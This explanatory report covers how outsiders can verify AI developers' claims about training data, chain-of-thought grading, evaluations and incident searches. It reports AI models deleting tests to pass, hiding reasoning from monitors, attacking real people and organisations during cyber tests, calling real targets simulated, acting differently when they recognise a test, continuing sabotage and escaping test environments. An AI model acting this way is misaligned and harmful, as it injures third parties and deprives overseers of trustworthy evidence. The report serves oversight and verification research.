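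The design assumes that nobody has broken into the trusted environment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. A commercial dispute over training data will usually involve opponents weaker than these states, but the developer owns the building and can spend as much time alone with the chips as it likes.

Isolated hardware could also solve the privacy problem in Proof-of-Training-Data. Shavit describes a cluster of computers that has no outside connection and keeps nothing after the job. The verifier holds only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The developer loads the originals into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, runs the tests and reports the result. Both sides have to trust the cluster, and Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". They are writing about rival states, though, and a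 company and its auditor may find it easier to agree on a cluster they both trust.

### "We used this data" and "we used no other data"

To show that it trained on a particular document, a developer needs evidence about only one part of the run. The developer shows that the document's hash is on the list it published before training, and the verifier re-runs the segment that includes the document. If the developer arranged the hashes in a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it, it can prove that a document is on a list of 10 billion with only about 34 hashes, without revealing the rest of the list. This could support a claim that the developer included certain safety training, for example, which Choi and colleagues list among the claims a company might make falsely.

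The claim "We used no other data" is false if the developer used even one undeclared document, including before the recorded run began. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that licenses training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's. The record of the later training would be genuine but would not include the scraped data. To rule this out, the verifier needs proof that the run started from random weights, or a complete record for the earlier model and any model before that. Synthetic data causes a similar problem, because the models that generated it also had training data.

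A document could also have entered during the run. Suppose a developer secretly adds 10,000 hospital notes of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens, to a run of 10 trillion tokens with 1,000 segments. Each segment contains 10 billion tokens, so the notes would enlarge one of them by 0.05%. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 1/32, or about 3%, which is roughly 60 times as large. A verifier would therefore have to pick the right segment out of 1,000 and then detect a much smaller difference than those tested.

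Exact replay would remove the second difficulty, because with no tolerance a single extra document would change the result. Liu and Sharma designed their system to repeat steps exactly, but it can catch the substitution only if it replays a step that used the notes. At the GPT-2 experiment's batch size of about 490,000 tokens, the notes would fill 11 steps. Replaying a random 1% of steps would catch the substitution only about 10% of the time. Raising this to 95% would require replaying nearly a quarter of all steps.

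The developer could also declare an altered version of the notes that nobody would recognise. Changing one comma gives a document a new hash, so an auditor who searches the list for the hashes of the original notes will not find an edited copy. Liu and Sharma partly address this by adding a second kind of hash that lets a verifier look for fragments of a document, but a summary in different words would share few fragments with the original. To find one, the auditor would have to read or search the data itself, which is another reason for the developer to keep the documents as well as their hashes.

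Finally, a complete record of one run shows nothing about other runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to look for undeclared runs. The developer keeps a register of what all its chips were doing, and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run. This might work for training a large model, which takes weeks on many thousands of chips. But fine-tuning an existing model on one hospital's notes takes so little computing that small errors in the register could easily hide it.

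## Training methods: the case of graders that read the model's reasoning

A complete list of training documents would not show how a developer scored a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Developers also make statements about this scoring, including that they do not reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally scored models on their chain of thought.

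### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Suppose a model has to repair a program to pass a set of tests. It writes "I can't find the bug, so I'll delete the test that fails", and then deletes the test. A monitor that reads the reasoning will catch this easily. But if the grader also reads that sentence and lowers the score, the model can raise its score either by leaving the tests alone or by deleting them without writing about it. If the grader tends to overlook deleted tests, training may well favour deleting them without mentioning it, which would deprive the monitor of its best evidence.

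Anthropic uses the term "Goodharting" for the general problem that a model trained on a measurement may learn to do well on it without improving in comparable situations. Anthropic warned in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that supervising chains of thought could distort its safety evaluations even when the training tasks looked quite different from the tests.

Even ungraded reasoning isn't a full record of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model describes its own reasoning completely and accurately. It relies on a weaker claim, that a model must handle internally any information its written reasoning never mentions, and that this limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be.

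### What the two companies disclosed

In the April update, Anthropic stated that it does not train against chains of thought "with two exceptions". The first was in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts. Some of the examples came from earlier models, and the filters that selected them had access to the reasoning. The second was a technical error that gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

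A grader that can see the model's reasoning may not be influenced by it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. But Anthropic reported that the exposed reasoning had in some cases reached preference models, which are trained to imitate people's judgements of an answer. A preference model could easily mark down an episode in which the model wrote that it meant to cheat. A developer could measure the effect by changing only the reasoning in stored episodes and scoring them again.

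Redwood Research counted at least two independent accidents at Anthropic. The earlier one exposed far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training for Opus 4.6. Anthropic then revised its figures in a further risk report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates:

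| Model | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affected, no separate figure | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview fell, although Anthropic had meanwhile found more leaks. One possible reason is that the August estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, while the April figure may include episodes it discarded. thezvi describes the new figures as lower bounds and quotes Anthropic's admission that it had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, "only to discover additional sources".

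OpenAI announced its own finding on 8 May 2026. A summary of the announcement by traeai, *Greg Brockman on X*, reports that OpenAI's policy is to avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, and that a small amount of accidental grading had affected released models. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's account, explains that some graders were language models that read whole transcripts, including the reasoning.

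The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (episodes). Redwood Research found it unclear whether this meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or only of the portion in which the grading took place, and assumed the worse case, that it meant all of it. Customers could read about the model's safety in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, nine weeks before they could learn about the grading.

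These admissions are fairly easy to believe, even though no outsider inspected the training runs, because a company gains little by inventing a mistake that weakens its own safety case. The exact shares deserve less confidence, since Anthropic's figure changed within four months.

### Finding the error in past runs

OpenAI found the grading because it had built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, and then used it to scan earlier runs. This shows why a developer should keep its training records. An engineer who wrote a grader two years ago may be sure that it never read the reasoning, but a stored copy of the grader's input can show that it did.

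A scan of the records can prove that the error occurred, but its ability to show that nothing else went wrong depends on how many errors it misses. If a detector finds nine in ten affected tasks and has flagged nine, the developer should expect that it missed about one more. The developer can estimate the miss rate by planting errors in a copy of the records and counting how many the detector finds, though the developer will probably plant only the types of error it already knows about.

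Anthropic published a test of this kind for a different detector, which monitors training for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). For about 90% of the realistic examples in the test, a key component of the detector flagged the example often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. Anthropic also described the examples it missed, such as a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. With a similar account of the chain-of-thought detectors, readers could judge how much to trust a scan that finds nothing.

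### Whether the grading did harm

For the harder claim, that the grading had no measurable effect, OpenAI offered two main lines of evidence, as Redwood Research describes them:

- **Graders.** OpenAI compared the scores of a grader that saw the reasoning with those of graders that did not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders whose instructions differed slightly.
- **Monitorability.** OpenAI measured how well a monitor could detect certain behaviour from the model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant (but not GPT-5.4 Thinking) without the error and found no difference in the score.

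The monitorability score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases it should and clears 95% of the rest would score 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything. OpenAI has released code for the metric along with some of the tests, but not those that depend on private or restricted data. The code simulates an evaluation with made-up outputs, so anyone who wants a real score has to supply a model and a monitor.

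Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 10% to 20%, evidence this strong would lower it to 12%. The 80% figure does not mean there is an 80% chance that the grading was harmless.

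OpenAI's tests could still miss effects that are very small or very specific. Blind graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores. The monitorability score would also fail to detect that a model had stopped mentioning one rare topic if it otherwise reasoned as before.

The review includes a hypothetical case of this. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories the affected grader reads, the model mentions that it wants power, and the grader lowers the score only then. The share of all trajectories with such a penalty is

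1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently a slip in the multiplication.) The model might gradually learn to leave out these remarks, and the developer would lose a warning that its model had bad goals. Redwood Research puts the chance that the grading suppressed concerning remarks of some kind at perhaps 3%.

Even then, monitoring would still be of some use. The reviewer expects such a model's reasoning would probably still reveal what it was doing if it tried to take a damaging action. The greater loss would be earlier evidence of the model's goals, from times when it had no opportunity to act on them.

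Fifteen penalties in a million may sound negligible, but their effect depends on how many millions of trajectories the run contained. The reviewer proposes measuring how much of the variation in reward comes from the grader's access to the reasoning:

influence = typical change in score from seeing the reasoning / standard deviation of all scores

If the reasoning's influence on the score is 1 in 10,000, the reviewer estimates that training on 100 million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 in which the reasoning alone determined the score. This is a rough rule, and the reviewer thinks teams at the leading companies probably know much more about it. OpenAI's run may have been so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeded the training done in almost all published research on how quickly this kind of training damages monitoring.

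OpenAI tried to address this with experiments that deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for those properties. It was less sure about rare remarks on bad goals, because these might disappear at a different speed. It asked OpenAI to test for them directly.

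Anthropic had less evidence of harmlessness to offer in April. It reported that Mythos Preview solved maths problems just as well when its reasoning was replaced with a paraphrase. This is decent evidence that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words, at least in maths, but it can't show whether the model left something out of its reasoning. Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed the model's reasoning.

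By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic had come to believe that exposing Mythos Preview's reasoning to graders had made that reasoning substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test of secret side tasks. Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful, meaning less true to how the model reached its answers. These results do not show that OpenAI's models suffered the same damage, because OpenAI exposed a smaller share of episodes and used different graders. But they make it harder to assume without evidence that accidental grading is harmless.

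### Three ways to read what a developer leaves out

OpenAI revised its account in response to Redwood Research but still left out some information, including the amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff also told the reviewer that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

The reviewer considers three ways to treat the details missing from OpenAI's account, and each leads to a different verdict. If readers assume the missing facts support OpenAI, the case that the grading did little damage looks very reasonable. If they give no weight to the staff's unexplained confidence, the case looks somewhat weaker, and the reviewer's 80% figure comes mostly from this approach. If they assume OpenAI picked its evidence to persuade, the account is "absolutely not convincing".

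Readers can judge each omission in a document separately. The amount of reinforcement learning is a trade secret, so overlooking its omission seems fair. Omitting the influence ratio deserves more suspicion, because publishing it would not reveal the size of the run and OpenAI had already compared the graders. The missing retraining of GPT-5.4 Thinking falls somewhere in between, because repeating a large training run is expensive.

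Anthropic's April update allows a small test of the three readings because the company published more in August. In the update, Anthropic gave no separate share for Opus 4.6, and it disclosed in a footnote beside that passage that it had removed some content to protect its intellectual property. Redwood Research took the 8% to apply to Opus 4.6 as well. A suspicious reader might have guessed that the real figure was even higher, but the August estimate was 0.2%. A charitable reader would have taken Anthropic's uncertainty about harm to Mythos Preview as a sign that there was probably no significant harm, which was also wrong. Only a reader who drew no conclusion from the gaps would have avoided both mistakes. One case can't show that this approach is always best, but it seems a sensible default when the developer has a plausible reason for its silence.

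### Statements about later models

Anthropic's August figures show that the problem continued after Mythos Preview. The share of exposed episodes was 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than ten times the 0.2% for Opus 4.6. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. A verifier could check after future training whether that goal was met. If the true share were 0.1%, a random sample of about 3,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of including at least one exposed episode. The verifier would need to see exactly what the grader received in each sampled episode.

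The August report covers events up to 15 July, so it can't settle the question for models that Anthropic finished training later. OpenAI's scan likewise covered past runs, so each new model needs its own scan. Redwood Research hopes that OpenAI's automatic detector will prevent the error from recurring, but the detector provides no evidence about a model until it has scanned that model.

A clean scan of a new model would also not rule out an indirect effect. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research points out that a new model may learn to imitate reasoning that grading has altered. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data, but does not specify whether that means the Thinking or the Instant version, or whether the data included chains of thought. OpenAI could therefore truthfully attest that no grader read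 Astra's reasoning even if Astra had picked up habits from a model whose reasoning a grader did read.

Training on final answers can also change how a model reasons, even if the grader sees nothing else. Redwood Research thinks this and inheritance could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns critics against concentrating too much on the grading alone. A useful attestation would therefore cover the model's ancestors and report a measurement of the finished model as well. An invented example:

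> Graders or filters used to train Model B received its chain of thought in 0.04% of episodes, all of them office tasks. We scanned every reinforcement learning run from 3 February to 19 June 2026 with a detector that found 47 of 50 errors we had planted. Model B also learned from 2 million transcripts written by Model A, whose reasoning a grader read in 1.5% of episodes. We have not measured what Model B inherited from Model A. Model B's monitorability score was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for Model A.

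## Evaluations: showing which test was run on which model

A score such as Model B's 0.81 is hard to interpret unless the developer also says which version of the model it tested and under what conditions. The more common statement "we tested the model and it passed" needs the same details, and it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

### What "we tested the model and it passed" claims

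| Part of the claim | Record that would support it | What could be wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| We tested these weights | A hash of the weights file, published on the day of the test | The result may belong to an earlier checkpoint |
| We used these settings | The full configuration, including hidden instructions, tools and the limit on reasoning | The same weights may score differently with other settings |
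| Safeguards were on, or off | A list of the active filters, and their logs | Readers may credit the model with refusals that came from a filter |
| We used this version of the test | Hashes of the questions, the test code and the grader's instructions | The developer may have dropped hard questions or changed the grader |
| We tried hard to draw out the model's abilities | A log of staff hours, prompts, tools and any extra training | The model may have failed because the testers made little effort |
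| The model had this many attempts | Transcripts of every attempt, including failures | One failure may look like proof that the model cannot do the task |
| We left out no results | A dated plan of all tests, and an entry for every run that started | The developer may have published only the favourable runs |
| We released the model we tested | A hash of the released weights, and evidence that they produce customers' answers | Customers may be using a different model |

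In a test of dangerous abilities, a model "passes" by failing the tasks. A developer that makes little effort is therefore more likely to get a reassuring result, even if it reports everything honestly. The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model completes a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95^k

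If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success is 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. A developer could truthfully report that "the model did not complete the task" after any of these tests, but the report would offer much reassurance only if the model had been given fifty attempts.

The testers' effort is the hardest part to verify. A log can show that they spent three weeks on a model and gave it a code editor, but not that a fourth week would have found nothing more. The best check is probably to give an outside team the same model and the same test. If the outside team gets much higher scores, the developer did not try hard enough. The outside team needs enough time, though, which SecureBio did not get with GPT-6 Astra.

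### Attestable Audits

Most of these records are only as trustworthy as the people who keep them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce this dependence by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, the isolated hardware that signs a report of what it ran. They assume that the developer won't show anyone its weights, that the auditor won't show the developer its questions, and that neither trusts the owner of the computers. Their method has three steps:

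1. **Preparation.** The environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a report covering both. The developer checks the report and sends its model in encrypted form. If the model is too large for the test hardware, the environment makes a compressed copy and signs a statement that links the copy's hash to the original's.
2. **Test.** A fresh environment receives the model from the developer, and the test code and questions from the auditor, all encrypted. It runs the test in a sealed-off area so that neither party's code can tamper with the result. It then signs a single overall score together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the signed record in a public log.
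3. **Use.** The developer loads the model into an environment that serves customers. This environment compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they don't match. Each customer receives an answer with a signature that links it to the question, the model and the test score.

A customer can therefore confirm that the answer came from the model that got the score, and could later show the signature to a regulator or a court. The method also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two models' results or releasing the wrong version.

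Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic chat.

| | Compressed model, in the enclave | Compressed model, ordinary processor | Uncompressed model, GPU |
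|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the enclave costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor without the enclave ($2.61, compared with $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave would also be too slow for many current evaluations, in which a model works on a long task with software tools. A test in which the model wrote a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU.

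Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 such an enclave could not split one model across several GPUs, so the largest models would not have fit.

Testing a compressed copy can understate the full model's abilities. The signature from the preparation step proves that the small copy came from the original, but the copy's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower, partly because it also had less room for text. If a compressed model fails a dangerous task, that is only weak evidence that the full model would fail too. For tests of dangerous abilities, the developer should submit the full model or show separately that compression makes little difference.

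As with other trusted hardware, everyone has to trust the maker, which here is Amazon. Running the test on several makers' hardware would let each reader choose which signature to believe, but it would also put the weights and the questions in more places, and a single broken enclave could leak them.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

Most AI services do not run in enclaves, so customers have to trust the provider about which model they are using. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that would save a provider money and are hard to notice in a single answer: switching to a smaller model, compressing the weights further, allowing less reasoning or reusing an old answer. An evaluator who tests a model through the same service has the same problem. This matters for safety because, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, outsiders' evaluation results may no longer be valid if the running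 model is a modified version of the one they tested.

A zero-knowledge proof can address this without trusted hardware. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to an answer, showing that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

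Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

- The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the fingerprint, which then covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100, a GPU common in data centres, can prove about 110 tokens per second.
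- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.
- Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

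Proving every answer would still be far too expensive for most services, but a provider could prove a sample. Demanding proofs for one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to GPU time. As with checks on training records, customers would have to choose the sample after the provider could no longer change its answers.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only for models that, like Maverick, activate only part of the network at a time. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Anthropic wrote one of its two verification programs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, to back up the security claims. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

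The most serious limit is that the proof may not cover the model a commercial service actually runs. These proofs work with whole numbers, while commercial services use approximate decimal arithmetic and often choose words partly at random. *Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, states that the server must therefore serve the exact whole-number version that the proof covers.

The two versions can give noticeably different answers. FlashProve's technical documents describe comparing 192 replies from ordinary arithmetic with the whole-number model's preferred tokens. None matched at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. These mismatches are not a sign of cheating. However, a provider that wanted to offer these proofs would have to serve the whole-number model, and evaluators would need to test that version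 too.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove the ordinary version instead. The service runs as usual and records its calculations. A separate program later proves that a random sample of them is correct within a tolerance for rounding. Song reports no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of honestly run calculations on five models.

But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song argues that this is enough to catch the most likely kinds of fraud, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proofs would need about 6.6 times the resources.

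Neither system covers Claude. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had publicly committed to developing a "prototype of provable inference", and FlashProve seems to fulfil that promise as worded. But the published code is an unmaintained research project, and Ticong found no announced plan to use it in Anthropic's commercial services. Claude's customers and outside evaluators must still rely on Anthropic's word or on access to its internal records.

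Governments have even less to rely on when the provider is another state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found none adequate against a provider with a state's resources.

### Results the developer leaves out

Even if every published result has a genuine signature, the developer may have chosen which results to publish. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of passing a certain safety test by luck. If the developer runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best result, the chance that it can show a pass is

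1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A public log makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. In Attestable Audits, the environment publishes the score, so a developer that submitted 20 checkpoints would leave 20 entries. But each entry identifies the model only by a hash, so readers couldn't tell that the 19 poor scores came from earlier versions of the product that scored well. A developer could also rehearse privately on similar questions.

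A plan published before testing would close part of this gap:

1. The developer lists the tests, the number of runs, the pass marks and the acceptable reasons for discarding a run.
2. It publishes the plan, or a hash of it if the details are sensitive.
3. The log gives every run a number when it starts.
4. The final report accounts for every number, including runs that crashed.

A missing run would then show up as a missing number. Leaving out a result can be reasonable, for instance when a bug made a task impossible. In that case, the developer can publish the score with and without that task. But the plan does not reveal tests run outside the log. It also does not stop a developer from choosing tests that its model does well on, and preventing that requires someone else to choose the tests.

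Results can also mislead depending on which runs are counted. In July 2026, several AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs (21%) for one model, Claude Mythos 5. Both figures appear to be correct, because eWeek's covers every model in the test. A developer that wanted to play down the problem could quote the lower figure without saying anything false.

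### When a sound test misses the behaviour that matters

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before releasing it, and its system card described the model's behaviour in those tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. That description may well be accurate, but a model can behave acceptably in thousands of test conversations and still do something alarming in a situation the tests didn't include, such as a long task in which its first attempts have failed and it has open access to the internet. Signing the original test results would not have revealed such behaviour.

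AISI disclosed the incident in August. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested the agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what the models could do. It found no real-world harm. On 23 October Anthropic and AISI (2026) published separate analyses of why the model had acted as it did.

Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in a transcript to see what they would do next. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 went on to the unauthorised attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than the 21% in the original test because each replay begins in a situation that had already led to trouble. It estimates what Mythos 5 does once in that situation, without measuring how often it gets there. The other models also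 had to continue a history they had not written, and on their own might have avoided that situation or got into different trouble.

AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that when AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked about as often as before. It agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead with it. An evaluation that only asked the model for its judgement would have made it look much safer than it was.

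Both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. But the two bodies disagreed about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have recognised that they were in an evaluation. This makes a big difference to how much confidence a lower attack rate deserves:

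observed rate = (share of runs recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

Suppose a new model attacks in 10% of test runs, but never when it recognises that a run is a test. If it recognises none of the runs, its expected attack rate in real use is also 10%. If it recognises half of them, the expected rate is 20%. If it recognises 90%, it attacks in every run it doesn't recognise, so the expected rate is 100%. A developer could truthfully attest to the 10% test result in all three cases.

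A good way to check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is to run the same task in several versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If the attack rate changes a lot between versions, the rate from any single version is a poor guide to real use. Counting the runs in which the model writes that it is in a test is less reliable, because that stated belief may be partly an excuse. AISI found that, in its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described real targets as simulated, which allowed it to continue with the task. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". The belief could also affect behaviour in either direction, since one model may be more careful when it suspects a test and another less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

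AISI had urged caution for similar reasons after an earlier set of tests, which measured how often models continued a sabotage attempt already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that models were becoming more aware of evaluations and that its tests covered only some kinds of bad behaviour. The zero result for Opus 4.7 could also be due to too few runs, since a model that continues sabotage 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 runs.

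The evidence for the latest model in the series is even weaker. eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, but did not give AISI the model to test before release. The improvement was therefore only self-attested at release, and it is impossible to tell from the two figures how much of the drop came from the model recognising the simulation.

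### Results before and after safeguards

AISI tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this is standard for cyber evaluations, and the four incidents it covers also took place without those safeguards. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI test, and AISI said that its setup did not reflect commercial use. Neither point makes AISI's result wrong, but the result applies to the model without the safeguards included in the released product.

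There is a good case for publishing results both with and without safeguards. Suppose that two invented models receive the same dangerous requests:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed without safeguards | 2% | 40% |
| Share that gets past the safeguards | 100% (it has none) | 5% |
| Requests completed with safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Requests completed if the safeguards fail | 2% | 40% |

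A system card that gave only the results with safeguards would make these models look equally safe, even though Model D depends entirely on its filters. Someone who stole Model D's weights could run it without the filters, and so might employees or selected customers to whom the developer has given a less restricted version. A regulator who knew both figures would want much stronger protection for Model D's weights and more frequent tests of its filters.

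The results without safeguards aren't enough on their own either. They would make Model D look 20 times as dangerous to the public as Model C, although an ordinary customer would get the same 2% from both. The developer would also have less reason to build good filters, because they wouldn't improve the reported results.

For a fair comparison, the developer has to use the same weights, questions and number of attempts in the tests with and without safeguards. Otherwise, something other than the safeguards may cause some of the difference. In the test with safeguards, the testers should also try to get around the filters, because people who want to misuse the model will. The result of that test goes out of date sooner, since a developer can change a filter overnight without retraining the model. The developer should therefore report the date and version of the filters with the result, and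 repeat the test after any major change.

One objection to publishing scores from tests without safeguards is that criminals could use a high score to choose which model to attack. A developer could address most of this concern by publishing a broad range, such as "30% to 50%", and giving the details to a regulator or an auditor. Another objection is that testing without safeguards is itself dangerous, as AISI's experience shows. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

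A developer can support some claims about its safeguards without running another risky test. If it says its monitor would have caught an earlier incident, it can run the monitor on the stored transcripts and publish how many the monitor flags. It should also include harmless transcripts to show how often the monitor raises false alarms.

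## Incidents: what a search of past transcripts can establish

Developers can also search stored transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. When a developer reports that "we found three incidents", the number depends on several steps, and a mistake in the early ones can make it too low:

1. Define an incident, preferably before looking.
2. List every record that could contain one.
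3. Search those records.
4. Measure how many incidents the search misses.
5. Notify the people and organisations affected.
6. Publish the result, and correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

Anthropic's search in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented example. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises run with Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

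### What counts as one incident

Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. In July it found three such incidents in six runs, because four of the runs had attacked the same company. Counting affected systems or scanned targets would give much larger numbers. In one incident, 15 real systems ran a malicious package that the model had published. In another, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. All of these figures are accurate, and a developer can choose which to report.

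A broader definition of an incident also raises the count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR's risk study of four companies documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents faked results. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. The companies facilitate such behaviour for internal safety testing, and Axios's sources said most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm.

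These figures don't contradict one another, but they can't be compared. For its later, wider scan, Anthropic reported severity only relative to the cases it already had, so readers can't tell how many milder cases there were.

### The records missing from the first search

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search a much larger store for these runs quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across the set in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

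The incident wasn't among the 141,006 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. A developer can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the list with one made for another purpose, such as the partner's record of tests or the bills for computing time. In Anthropic's case, preparing to show the records to an outsider exposed the gap before the outsider had reported anything.

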